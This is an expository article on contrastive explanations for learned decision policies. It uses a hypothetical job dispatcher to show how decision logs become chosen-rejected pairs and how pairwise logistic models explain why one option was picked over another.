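# Contrastive explanations for choices made by learned decision policies

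## What a contrastive question about a policy asks

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". People ask such questions about each other's decisions and about those made by programs, such as why a navigation system chose the ring road rather than the bridge, or why scheduling software ran one job and left another waiting. If a person wrote the program's rules, the answer is in those rules, but if the program learned them from data or by trial and error, nobody wrote the answer down and someone has to reconstruct it.

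A program's policy is the rule that maps a situation to a choice, and its candidate set is the options open to it at one decision. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a policy π takes a state *s* and returns either one action or a probability for each action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Many policies choose using scores. For each action, the standard algorithm Q-learning estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the program can expect if it takes *a* now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The policy then takes the action with the highest score.

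Nothing in this procedure produces a reason. Each step of training only nudges the score towards what the program has just experienced:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward received, *s′* the next state, α the size of the nudge and γ the discount on later rewards. After many thousands of nudges, a single score combines the effects of urgency, cost and whatever else affected the rewards. An observer can see from the score how strongly the policy favours a candidate, but not why. When a neural network computes the score, an observer can inspect every multiplication, but nobody has assigned meanings to the weights. Saulières attributes the opacity of recent AI models largely to such networks. A policy that learned by copying human decisions is no easier to interpret, because its training data usually record which option the person chose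 but not why.

In a hypothetical example, a dispatcher policy decides which job a machine runs next. Three jobs are waiting, and the policy picks job A.

| Job | Slack before deadline | Work | Machine setup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 4 hours | none | chosen |
| B | 5 hours | 2 hours | needed | rejected |
| C | 3 hours | 1 hour | none | rejected |

Slack is a job's spare time before its deadline, and setup is refitting the machine before work can start. The table is a simple decision trace, a record of the candidates in one decision, their features and the choice.

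### Fact, foil and the difference condition

Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". For the dispatcher, the fact is the choice of A, and the foil may be the choice of B or of C. Peter Lipton did the most to work out what an answer to such a question has to contain. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the idea that to explain something is to give its causes. But every event has many causes, and most of them are useless to the person asking. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it.

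Lipton proposed using the foil to select which causes to cite. Under his difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of ...". Tim Miller quotes this condition in his survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), Lipton gives the example of plants that do poorly in front of his house while those at the back thrive. Fertile soil cannot explain the contrast if the soil is the same on both sides, but steady light can if only the plants at the back get it.

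A new foil can therefore call for a new answer. Suppose the dispatcher does favour jobs without setup. Then "A needs no setup" explains why A ran rather than B, which needs setup, but not why A ran rather than C, which needs none either. Lipton makes the same point about a famine in India, an example he takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in a year with rain, and the government's failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than a country that had reserves. Neither explanation is more correct, because they answer different questions.

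Saying that A got the highest score, so the policy could not also have picked B, does not explain why it picked A rather than B, because the same answer would apply to C or any other job in the queue. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls this pattern the exclusion model, in which one explains the fact alone and then notes that it ruled out the foil. He objects that such an answer would serve equally well for every incompatible foil, whereas a contrastive explanation may work for one foil and not another. A race held at high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, if Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie does not, but it will not explain why Johnson beat Williams, another high-altitude specialist.

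David Lewis had proposed a subtler rule, which was to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. For example, the invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass Lewis's test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. In the dispatcher example, Lewis's rule likewise accepts A's freedom from setup as an explanation of A over C, because it would not have been a cause of C's being picked. The difference condition rejects this explanation because C needs no setup either.

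Lipton conceded that his condition was too simple. One gap is that he had no general principle for identifying the "corresponding" event whose absence matters. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is plainly not the one that matters. A candidate set removes much of this difficulty because the same features describe every candidate, so A's slack corresponds to B's slack. Miller's later formal definition has the same structure. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates a contrastive cause as a pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩, the same variables with one set of values for the fact and another for the foil. For A against B, X might be setup, with the values "none" and "needed", or slack, with the values 2 and 5. Lipton's missing event becomes a different value of the same variable, which suits quantities like hours better than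 presence and absence do.

The other gap matters more for policies. Real cases seldom have only one difference, and Lipton left open what an explanation requires when there are several, especially when they work against each other. A and B differ in all three features. A has less slack and needs no setup, but it takes twice as long, which would have made a dispatcher that favors short jobs less likely to choose it. Lipton's 1992 essay helps a little here, because it pairs the difference condition with a requirement that a cause significantly raise the likelihood of its effect. By that test, A's four hours of work do not explain why such a dispatcher chose it, even though they clearly distinguish A from B. The test rules out some differences but gives no way to weigh those that remain, which a policy that scores candidates does at every decision.

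The question itself is also ambiguous. "Why did A run while B waited?" compares two objects, whereas "Why did the policy, in this situation, take A and not B?" concerns one situation that could have ended in two ways. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in a logical framework partly inspired by Lipton. To compare two objects, its method produces a formula for each object and a third for their shared context, keeping the three as short as possible overall. If the objects are a cat and a dog, "cannot fly" would not be among the differences, but it may belong in the shared context because it separates both animals from crows. Likewise, in a comparison of A with C, the lack of setup would be context at most. For the question about a single situation, one possible answer is the smallest change that would have led to the other outcome. That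 is useful to someone who wants B to run next time, but it is different information from a comparison of A and B as they stood.

### Who supplies the foil

People often leave the foil unspoken. Someone who asks a friend why he was late is asking why he was late rather than on time, not why he came at all. Sometimes the questioner states the foil only after an answer fails to address it. In another of Lipton's examples, a man says he went to see *Candide* because he was in the mood for a musical, and his questioner then asks why he chose *Candide* rather than *Anything Goes*.

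An explanation program can take its foil from the user or use the runner-up, the candidate with the second-highest score. In several of the methods that Saulières reviews, the user proposes an alternative action and the program compares it with the action the policy took. The runner-up appeals to engineers because it shows what put the chosen action ahead of its closest alternative. But the program needs access to the scores to identify the runner-up, and the dispatcher's table doesn't show whether B or C came second.

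The two foils also suit different people. A foreman whose customer is waiting for B wants to know about B, even if the policy nearly chose C. If the program silently substitutes C, he gets a correct answer to a question he did not ask, and by the difference condition the reasons in it may have nothing to do with B. A user can also name an option that was never in the candidate set, such as a job whose materials had not arrived. The explanation is then whatever kept that job out of the set, which a comparison of scores will not show.

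### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the foreman hears, "The dispatcher ran A rather than B because A had less slack." He could take this to mean that the policy tends to pick jobs with less slack. He could take it to mean that slack affected this particular choice, so the policy might have chosen B if its input had contained a different slack value. Or he could take it as a defence of the choice, because A was close to its deadline and running B first would have made A late.

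Each of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose the dispatcher never reads slack but reads a customer-priority code, and priority customers happen to send jobs with tight deadlines. The pattern is real, and slack predicts the dispatcher's choices well, but it does not influence them. Or the dispatcher may react to slack when A's customer would not have minded a delay. In that case, slack moved the policy towards a poor choice.

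A pattern in a policy's choices is not enough to establish their cause. Lipton points out that contrastive explanation closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, his version of the controlled experiment. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, the investigator may infer that it is a cause. The dispatcher's jobs do not meet this requirement, because A and B differ in three recorded features and A and C in two, and the jobs may also differ in ways the table leaves out. To find out what caused the policy's choice, someone has to intervene, for instance by altering one input and checking whether the choice changes.

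Research on explaining reinforcement learning divides along a similar line. Saulières sorts works that explain single actions into two groups. In 54 works, the explanation identifies the features of the situation that led to the choice, and in 31 it justifies the choice by its expected results. Both groups contain answers to "why *a* rather than *a′*?". Five works describe a situation close to the real one in which the policy would have chosen *a′*. Another four compare what would follow from each action, such as the kind of state it would lead to.

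An explanation by results can also explain why the program made its choice, but only if those results influenced the choice. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built explanations for a program that schedules nurses. ("Policy" in their title means a written rule, not a learned one.) The program incurs penalty points for breaking a rule, such as seven for staffing a night shift with one nurse when it needs three, and three for splitting a nurse's weekly days off. To explain an assignment, their system works out what would have happened without it and reports the undesirable events. Since the scheduler picks its timetable to avoid those same penalties, the explanation of why a choice was good is also roughly the explanation of why the program made it. This can't be assumed of a learned dispatcher. An analyst can correctly compute that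 B would have made A late even if the policy never represented that delay.

### One choice and the whole policy

The question "why A rather than B?" is about one decision, while "how does this dispatcher choose?" is about all of its decisions. The second kind of question has attracted more work. Saulières counts 176 works that explain whole policies and 90 that explain single actions. If a policy is in readable form, such as a short list of rules, a reader can derive the explanation of any single choice from it. But an explanation of a single choice is not enough to explain the policy. If the dispatcher chose job A over job B this morning because of slack, slack may not decide most of its choices, or even tomorrow's choice between two other jobs.

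Some questions fall between a single decision and the whole policy. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of all requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". Explaining any one of those picks is pointless, because each is reasonable and only their frequency is odd. Describing the whole policy is too broad, because it would also cover everything the recommender does properly. The researchers propose explaining a behaviour instead, which they define as any function that gives a policy a number for how strongly it shows a given pattern. They have not built a method for this, but they sketch how three existing ones could be adapted.

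A foreman might ask this sort of question about the dispatcher too, such as why jobs that need setup always seem to wait. He can't answer it from the decision in the table, because B might have lost on slack alone. He would need to look at many decisions in which a job that needed setup competed with one that didn't.

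## Turning decision records into chosen–rejected pairs

An ordinary log may not be enough to answer the foreman's question about jobs that need setup. An entry such as "14:05, machine 3, job A" records the choice of A but nothing about B or C. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, similarly criticises the entry "selected tool A" for leaving out the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time.

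If the log contains the rejected candidates, an analyst can turn each decision into chosen–rejected pairs. Each pair contains the chosen candidate and one candidate rejected in the same decision. The analyst can then train a classifier on these pairs to predict which of two candidates the policy would pick.

### What a trace has to contain

The table lists the parts of a usable trace, with invented entries for the dispatcher.

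| Part of the trace | Dispatcher entry | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | time, idle machines, previous job | Does the policy choose differently in other circumstances? |
| Choice | A | Which candidate is the fact? |
| Rejected candidates | B, C | Why A rather than anything else? |
| Candidates filtered out beforehand, and why | D, materials missing | Did D lose, or did it never compete? |
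| Features at decision time | slack of 2, 5 and 3 hours | Which differences could have affected the choice? |
| Scores or probabilities | A 0.5, C 0.4, B 0.1 | Which job came second, and how close was it? |
| Policy version | version 12 | Did the same rule make these two decisions? |
| Randomness | random seed, tie-breaking rule | Did A win on its score or by luck? |

*Brain API* (2026), which presents a system for controlling AI agents through written rules, tested how much a fuller record helps. The researchers posed six questions an auditor might ask and allowed only the record as evidence. A full decision record was enough to answer all six. The log of an ordinary admission controller, which allows or blocks a single proposed action, was enough for two. Two of the other four questions concerned alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. The remaining two were which option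 the system chose from among several and whether anyone could reproduce the decision. The researchers designed both the questions and the record, so the perfect score means little, but the four failures are a fair guide to what a thin log leaves out.

Another possible check is to compare the candidate the system took in each decision with the highest-ranked candidate that the rules allowed. This works only if the record shows both how the candidates were ranked and which ones the rules allowed.

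Many existing formats were not built for choices among several candidates. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares eight of them. One, the Canonical Action Representation, stores the policy version, the verdict, the time and a hash of the system's state. An auditor can use the hash, a short fingerprint of the state, to confirm that a saved copy is unaltered, but cannot recover slack or setup from the hash. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a trace is adequate only if someone can reconstruct both the decision and its context, meaning the available data, the model version, the computed features and the thresholds. That is enough for a decision to approve or block a single case, but the record of a choice among several candidates must also include the rejected ones.

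Sometimes there are no rejected alternatives to log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for logging them only "when the system represented them". A language model that writes one answer directly may never have represented a second. An analyst can generate other answers afterwards and use them as foils, but the model did not reject them in any ordinary sense.

Storage is a smaller problem than it seems. *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (2026) considers a recommender that fills a short list from a large pool, and finds that exact replay needs storage roughly proportional to the number of candidates. The program has already computed the values to choose among them, so the extra work is mainly writing them down. Its trace records each item's learned score separately from its score after the operator's settings adjust it. Without both,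 an analyst could mistake an operator's rule for something the policy had learned.

### CARE and TRACER

*CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks the next chemical experiment from a fixed list of reaction conditions. In each round, a conventional statistical policy proposes a default candidate. A program written by a large language model ranks the remaining conditions and supplies an alternative, sometimes after a refinement step. A gate then chooses between the two.

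Before CARE receives the experiment's result, it records what it sent to the language model, the program the model returned, the checks on that program, both candidates, the gate's calculation, and the selection with its reason. It records the result afterwards in a separate entry. The separation matters because Liu and colleagues tested CARE by replaying completed experiments, so the outcome of every condition was already on file.

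In one round, the gate replaced the default with an alternative that the statistical policy had ranked second. The alternative scored 0.862, and any score of zero or above was enough for the switch. It then yielded 78.79%, below the 81.79% that CARE had already found, while the default would have yielded 87.00%. Because CARE stored the reasons for the switch before the result was known, an analyst can still see what favoured the alternative, in a record unaffected by the poor result.

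CARE also shows why a decision record should identify the policy version that made the choice. In four rounds of one ten-round run, CARE ranked the candidates with a newly revised program, then returned to an earlier one after a disappointing result. A log of the program active at the end of each round would attribute those four decisions to the wrong program. CARE saves the program's exact text because the language model's output is partly random, so an analyst could not recover a missing program by repeating the request.

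*TRACER* (Rida, 2026) uses a much less detailed trace, consisting of only an input text and the category that a language model gave it. Companies already keep these records for billing and compliance. TRACER needs only these records to train a surrogate that costs less to run. The surrogate handles the inputs where it is likely to agree with the language model and leaves the rest to the language model.

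The decision records are not enough to explain why a bank customer's message went into one category rather than another. The prompt lists 77 categories, so an analyst can name 76 foils, but the trace has no features for the categories and no scores to show which came second. The chosen category may not even be on the list. On another task with 150 permitted categories, the language model invented seven more.

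TRACER does produce what Rida calls contrastive boundary pairs, which may help an operator understand the routing but not the choice of category. Each pair consists of two messages in the same category, one that the surrogate handled and one that it passed on to the language model. For example, the surrogate handled "Are there ATM fees?" but passed on a vaguer question about getting cash from the customer's home country.

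### From one decision to many pairs

A decision with *m* candidates gives *m* − 1 chosen–rejected pairs. When the dispatcher chooses A from A, B and C, the pairs are A over B and A over C. They do not show whether the dispatcher would have preferred B or C without A. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) make the same point about programs that learn scheduling from human experts and from a simulated expert that follows rules. Seeing an expert start one task shows which task came first, but not how the others ranked.

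If the trace has scores, they order all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of the *m* candidates. The dispatcher's invented scores in the table above add a third pair, C over B. Ten candidates give 9 pairs from the choice alone and 45 from the scores. The extra pairs are good evidence of how the policy scores jobs, but they are not choices it made.

Gombolay and colleagues describe each pair by subtracting one candidate's features from the other's. They include both orders, labelling the pair 1 when the chosen task comes first and 0 when it comes second:

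[*context*, *x*(chosen) − *x*(rejected)] → 1

[*context*, *x*(rejected) − *x*(chosen)] → 0

Here *x* is a candidate's list of features. With setup coded as 1 if needed and 0 if not, the dispatcher's decision becomes:

| Pair | Slack | Work | Setup | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −3 | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| B − A | +3 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| A − C | −1 | +3 | 0 | 1 |
| C − A | +1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with C excludes setup, as Lipton's difference condition does. But subtraction also removes anything that is the same for every candidate, such as the number of idle machines, which may still affect the choice. For example, a dispatcher might favour short jobs only when few machines are idle.

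The formulas keep *context* outside the subtraction. Context alone cannot favour either candidate, because A − B and B − A have the same context and opposite labels. It can only change how much a difference counts. For instance, two extra hours of work can matter more when one machine is free. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) adds a learned code for the person who made each decision, since people schedule differently. An analyst whose log covers several versions of a policy could add the version in the same way.

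Subtraction also loses absolute levels. Slack of 2 and 5 hours gives the same difference as slack of 52 and 55 hours, though a policy might ignore slack when both deadlines are days away. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* by placing the two candidates' features side by side. They wanted to explain Decima, a neural network that decides which step of which computing job runs next. Keeping both sets of features makes the learning problem harder. Gombolay and colleagues warn that it requires a very large training set, and they sometimes had only 15 demonstrated schedules, whereas Hu and colleagues had 252,472 training pairs.

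A decision to run nothing gives no pairs, because there is no chosen candidate. Gombolay and colleagues also record these decisions, and train a second classifier on them to predict whether the expert will act or wait. If an analyst leaves these decisions out, the pairs can show which job the dispatcher prefers but not why it sometimes leaves a machine idle.

### Choosing and weighting foils

Pairing each choice with every foil is simple when the queue is short, but one of CARE's tasks has 11,088 conditions, five of them already tested at the start. Thirty runs of ten rounds would give about 3.3 million pairs from only 300 choices. Most of these pairs would add little, because each choice would be the winner in more than 11,000 of them.

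An analyst can instead sample foils at random or favour those that nearly won. Random foils are often easy to beat. If A is due today and most of the queue is due next month, slack alone separates nearly every pair, and the classifier learns little about how the dispatcher decides between two urgent jobs. Foils that nearly won show how the dispatcher makes close decisions, but if they are all urgent too, slack hardly varies within a pair and may look unimportant even if it matters most overall. A mixture is safer if people may ask about any job in the queue.

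CARE's gate compares two candidates, so the one it rejects is a near foil. In the same task, 225 of the 300 rounds had an eligible alternative, and the gate chose it in 36. Those 225 pairs are the right data for explaining the gate. To explain why a third condition lost, an analyst would need the rankings that produced the two candidates.

Without weights, long queues dominate the training data. A queue of three jobs gives two pairs and a queue of 101 gives a hundred, so the decision from the longer queue counts fifty times as much. Giving each pair from a queue of *m* jobs a weight of 1/(*m* − 1) makes every decision count equally. Pairs from the same decision share a winner, so they are not independent observations, and a policy may behave differently when the queue is long. Gombolay and colleagues treat the extra examples from larger sets as an advantage, which is reasonable when demonstrations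 are scarce.

The counts in Hu and colleagues' experiment suggest how large the effect can be. Besides pairs, they built 1,796,180 training triplets, each with one winner and two losers. If they formed every possible triplet, the ratio of triplets to pairs implies that the average training pair came from a queue of about 16 candidates and the average test pair from a queue of about 10. The training queues therefore seem to have been more crowded, even though each set came from 500 jobs drawn in the same way.

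The order within a pair matters because a classifier can learn it. Hu and colleagues' pseudocode writes the winner last in every group, so a classifier trained on data in that order could predict every winner from its position alone. Shuffling the candidates or including both orders prevents this. Either choice also affects how to interpret the later test scores.

Finally, all the pairs from one decision should go in either the training set or the test set. If A over B is in the training set and A over C is in the test set, the classifier may do well only because A was also chosen in the training data. Neighbouring decisions overlap too, since B may wait in the queue through twenty of them. Splitting by episode (a whole run, such as a day's schedule) is safer. Hu and colleagues did this by dividing the jobs into two separate groups and running Decima on each. Splitting by episode would be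 less effective for CARE, because every episode draws on the same list of conditions.

### How the pairs can mislead

The easiest mistake is to use feature values from after the choice. Suppose the dispatcher chose job A, which had 2 hours of slack, over job B, which had 5. B starts when A finishes, four hours later. If the database stores each job's slack at its start, it will show 2 hours for A and 1 for B. A classifier trained on those figures would learn that the dispatcher prefers jobs with more slack, when A in fact had less. The error is hard to spot because slack is a legitimate feature and only the time of measurement is wrong.

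Outcomes cause the same problem, known as leakage, in a more obvious form. In another of CARE's rounds, the condition that the gate chose reached 93.42% conversion, while the one it rejected had 0% in the dataset. A classifier given those figures could easily tell the two apart, but CARE could not have used them to choose. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a general service for learning from logged decisions. The service guards against leakage by recording each decision when it happens and attaching the reward later, so an analyst can leave out everything that arrived after the choice.

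Another problem arises when the policy chooses partly at random. A dispatcher that samples jobs with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for B favours A but will run C four times in ten. In those cases, the correct answer to "why C rather than A?" is that C was drawn by chance and no difference between the jobs explains the choice. An analyst could not tell this without the probabilities.

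Decima works somewhat like this, choosing at random among its highest-scoring candidates, which improves its schedules. Hu and colleagues found that the randomness made it harder to train a readable imitation, so they labelled the most probable candidate as the winner. Their pairs therefore explain which candidate Decima favours, which may not be the one it ran. The labels are also the same whether the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01.

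Labelling the actual choice as chosen does less harm when the log is large and the choices are only modestly random. Gombolay and colleagues still learned a good approximation of their expert's rule when the expert picked the wrong task up to 20% of the time. This result gives some reassurance about general patterns, but not about the explanation of any single choice.

Limited coverage is the hardest problem to fix. A log contains only the situations the policy reached, which depend partly on its own earlier choices. If the dispatcher always runs urgent jobs early, it will rarely face a queue full of overdue ones, and the pairs will contain little evidence of what it would do there. In Hu and colleagues' test, the imitation matched about 92% of Decima's choices, but Decima's own scheduling had created every queue in the test. When the imitation runs the cluster itself, its mistakes may lead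 to queues that Decima would have avoided.

An analyst who can run the policy can give it unusual queues and log what it does. Another policy's decisions do not serve the same purpose. Hu and colleagues trained their imitation of Decima further on the choices of a simple fair-sharing scheduler. The imitation then scheduled jobs better in some difficult cases, but to that extent it no longer described Decima.

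As TRACER's surrogate handles more inputs, the language model labels fewer, so fewer new traces are recorded. On the banking messages, with the strictest setting, the surrogate handled 83.2% of the test inputs, so the language model would have labelled only the remaining sixth. Rida counts this as a benefit, because the new traces come from the inputs where the surrogate most needs help. But someone who used only those later traces to describe the language model's choices would see mostly hard cases. The experiment apparently did not test how this reduction in traces affects the surrogate, since its store of traces grew by a full batch of about 2,000 each day, even though the surrogate could already handle 73% of the traffic after the first day.

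## Explaining a choice with a pairwise classifier

The rows A − B and A − C in the table of pairs are already in the form that the simplest classifier needs. It gives each feature a weight, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. A positive sum is a prediction that the policy chose the first candidate. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0, turns the sum into a probability:

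P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*w* · [*x*(*a*) − *x*(*b*)])

Here *w* is the list of weights, *x*(*a*) is the list of *a*'s features, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". Each candidate has its own score *s* = *w* · *x*, and only the gap between two scores matters.

Most logistic regressions also add a constant, called an intercept, to the sum, but this one should not. Exactly one of the two candidates won, so swapping them has to turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.12. Without an intercept, the formula guarantees this, because swapping reverses the sign of the sum and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). With an intercept of 0.5, if two jobs were identical, the one the analyst wrote first would get a 62% chance instead of 50%.

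### The model's relatives

This is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength *p* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Writing each strength as exp(*s*) turns that fraction into σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ). The basic model estimates one strength per player from past results, which would be little use for the dispatcher, since a job leaves the queue the first time it wins. Computing the strength from features lets the model apply logged data on old jobs to new ones. It also makes an explanation possible, because a strength estimated directly has no components for an explanation to cite.

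Economists use a version that covers the whole candidate set, the conditional logit of McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*:

P(*a* from the set) = exp[*s*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*s*(*c*)]

The sum runs over every candidate *c*. With two candidates, this is the pairwise formula. With more, the probability that *a* was chosen, given that the choice was either *a* or *b*, is still the pairwise probability. Fitting the conditional logit directly counts each decision once, which keeps decisions with long queues from dominating the fit and makes the 1/(*m* − 1) weights unnecessary.

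The probabilities need interpretation when the policy is deterministic. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 imagined a person drawing a slightly different scale of values on each occasion and picking the best option by that scale. McFadden points out that this is formally equivalent to drawing different people, each with fixed values. The second reading suits a dispatcher that never chooses at random. A probability of 0.88 for A over B means that in pairs with the same weighted difference, the favoured job won about 88% of the time, and things the features leave out decided the rest. It does not mean that the dispatcher would pick B 12 times in 100 if the same queue came back.

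Computer scientists arrived at the same differences through learning to rank. In *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016) trained planning programs to judge which of two intermediate states is closer to the goal, pairing only states from the same problem. Their method, a ranking support vector machine, requires the weighted difference to exceed a margin of 1 and penalises any shortfall. It gives no probabilities, but the weighted difference breaks down into contributions in the same way.

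Their results also show that a score can rank states well even when its level is a poor estimate of the distance to the goal. On a set of transport problems, weights fitted to predict that distance had a typical error of 28 steps, while weights fitted to rank the states had an error of 162. The ranking weights still ordered the states better, and the planner solved 20 problems with them, compared with 4 using the distance weights.

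### Fitting the weights

The usual way to fit *w* is to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. If *d*ᵢ is the chosen candidate's features minus the rejected one's in pair *i*, the program maximises

Σ ln σ(*w* · *d*ᵢ) − λ‖*w*‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It does so in small steps, each of which moves *w* in the direction Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ − 2λ*w*. Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the current weights give to the actual winner, so a pair that the classifier already predicts with confidence hardly moves the weights and a surprising one moves them a lot.

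Suppose all the weights start at zero, which makes every *p*ᵢ equal to 0.5. The pair A − B then changes each weight by half the difference in that feature: −1.5 for slack, +1 for work and −0.5 for setup. The pair A − C adds −0.5 for slack and +1.5 for work. After this one decision, the classifier would favour urgent jobs and jobs without setup, but also long jobs, because A happened to be the longest in its queue. The weight on work becomes negative only after training on other decisions, in which short jobs were chosen.

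Without an intercept, reversed pairs add no information, because B − A with label 0 contributes the same term as A − B with label 1. If the analyst includes both orders, the software counts each observation twice and reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.4.

If the dispatcher follows a fixed weighted sum with no randomness, some set of weights predicts every pair correctly, and doubling those weights makes the recorded choices even more probable. Without a penalty, the weights would therefore grow without limit. With a penalty, the weights and the predicted probabilities both depend on its strength, λ, so the ratios between weights are safer to report than the weights themselves. Garrett and colleagues set the strength of their penalty by testing on problems left out of training, and found that results were worse when it was too strong or too weak.

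### A against B and A against C

Suppose fitting the dispatcher's log gives weights of −0.5 per hour of slack, −0.25 per hour of work and −1 for setup. All three are negative, so the dispatcher tends to prefer jobs that are urgent, short and ready to run.

The log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal the weighted sum inside σ. Each feature therefore contributes its own term, *w*ₖ[*x*ₖ(*a*) − *x*ₖ(*b*)], and these contributions add up exactly to the log-odds.

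| Comparison | Slack | Work | Setup | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −3 × −0.5 = +1.5 | +2 × −0.25 = −0.5 | −1 × −1 = +1.0 | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| A over C | −1 × −0.5 = +0.5 | +3 × −0.25 = −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.44 |

The weights let an analyst compare how much each difference matters, which Lipton's condition did not. Slack matters most, setup somewhat less, and A's longer running time counts against it without changing the result. These contributions add up only on the log-odds scale. Removing the slack difference alone would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.62, and removing the setup difference alone would lower it to 0.73, but these drops can't be read as shares of a total.

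The classifier gives A only a 44% chance against C, so it predicts that the dispatcher would run C, but the dispatcher ran A. A program that printed the largest positive contribution would still print "because A had less slack", which sounds like the explanation for running A rather than B. Because the classifier predicted the opposite choice, it cannot explain why A ran rather than C, and the program should report that.

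Chance does not explain the miss well. In the sample trace, the dispatcher gave A a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.4, so the log-odds of A over C were +0.22. The classifier's −0.25 reverses that preference. For A over B, the trace gives ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.6, fairly close to the classifier's 2.0. When a log contains scores, an analyst can check the size of each explanation as well as its direction.

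The missing reason might be a feature that nobody recorded, or a weight that changes with the situation. If the dispatcher favors short jobs only when few machines are idle, and several were idle when it chose A, then work should have had zero weight in this decision. The log-odds for A over C would be +0.5 and the probability 0.62. The model can include this effect through a term that multiplies the number of idle machines by the difference in work, which preserves the symmetry between the candidates. But the analyst should first check that the new term improves predictions for other decisions, because a classifier with enough extra terms can fit any single choice.

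### Putting the result into words

The numbers could be explained to the foreman who asked about B like this: "A had 3 hours less slack than B and needed no setup. In this dispatcher's past choices, advantages like these have usually outweighed 2 extra hours of work." The explanation includes A's 2 extra hours, since leaving them out would make the choice look more clear-cut than it was. It also avoids the word "because", since a pattern in the log may not be the cause of the choice.

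Ratios of weights are easier to understand than log-odds. For this dispatcher, a setup counts as much as 2 hours of slack or 4 hours of work. B would have been as likely to be chosen as A if its slack had been 1 hour instead of 5.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used the conditional logit to study learned policies. They showed three AI models a mock shopping page with eight products and asked each model to pick one for a typical buyer. In about 3,800 to 3,900 usable trials per model, they shuffled the products' positions, assigned badges at random and varied prices, ratings and review counts. Some of the fitted weights were:

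| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row rather than bottom | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column rather than fourth | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Natural logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 compares two otherwise equal listings in the same column. One is in the top row and has the badge, but costs twice as much. Its contributions are +1.22 for the row, +1.06 for the badge and −1.12 for the price, which add up to 1.16, so the model chooses it with a probability of 0.76. Its position on the page is a large part of the explanation, although a shopper would be unlikely to accept that as a good reason to pay double. Allouah and colleagues also express the weights as prices.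 The badge offsets a 92% higher price for Claude Sonnet 4 and a 138% higher price for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The experimenters set the positions and badges at random, so these weights measure how each one affects the choice. The dispatcher's ordinary log wasn't randomized, so weights fitted to it may not measure those effects. The experimental weights also apply to only one version of a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview and the top row in its official release, so an explanation fitted to the preview would have the effect of position backwards for the release.

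### Features that move together

Weights are hard to determine when features vary together. Suppose that in the dispatcher's log, a job that needed setup always took four hours longer than a rival that didn't, and jobs with the same setup needs took equally long. The log would then provide no way to separate the effects of setup and length. All three sets of weights below fit the log equally well, because each gives a job with both disadvantages a penalty of 2. They give different results for A and B, where the job without setup is the longer one.

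| Weight on work | Weight on setup | Work contribution, A over B | Setup contribution, A over B | Log-odds with slack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
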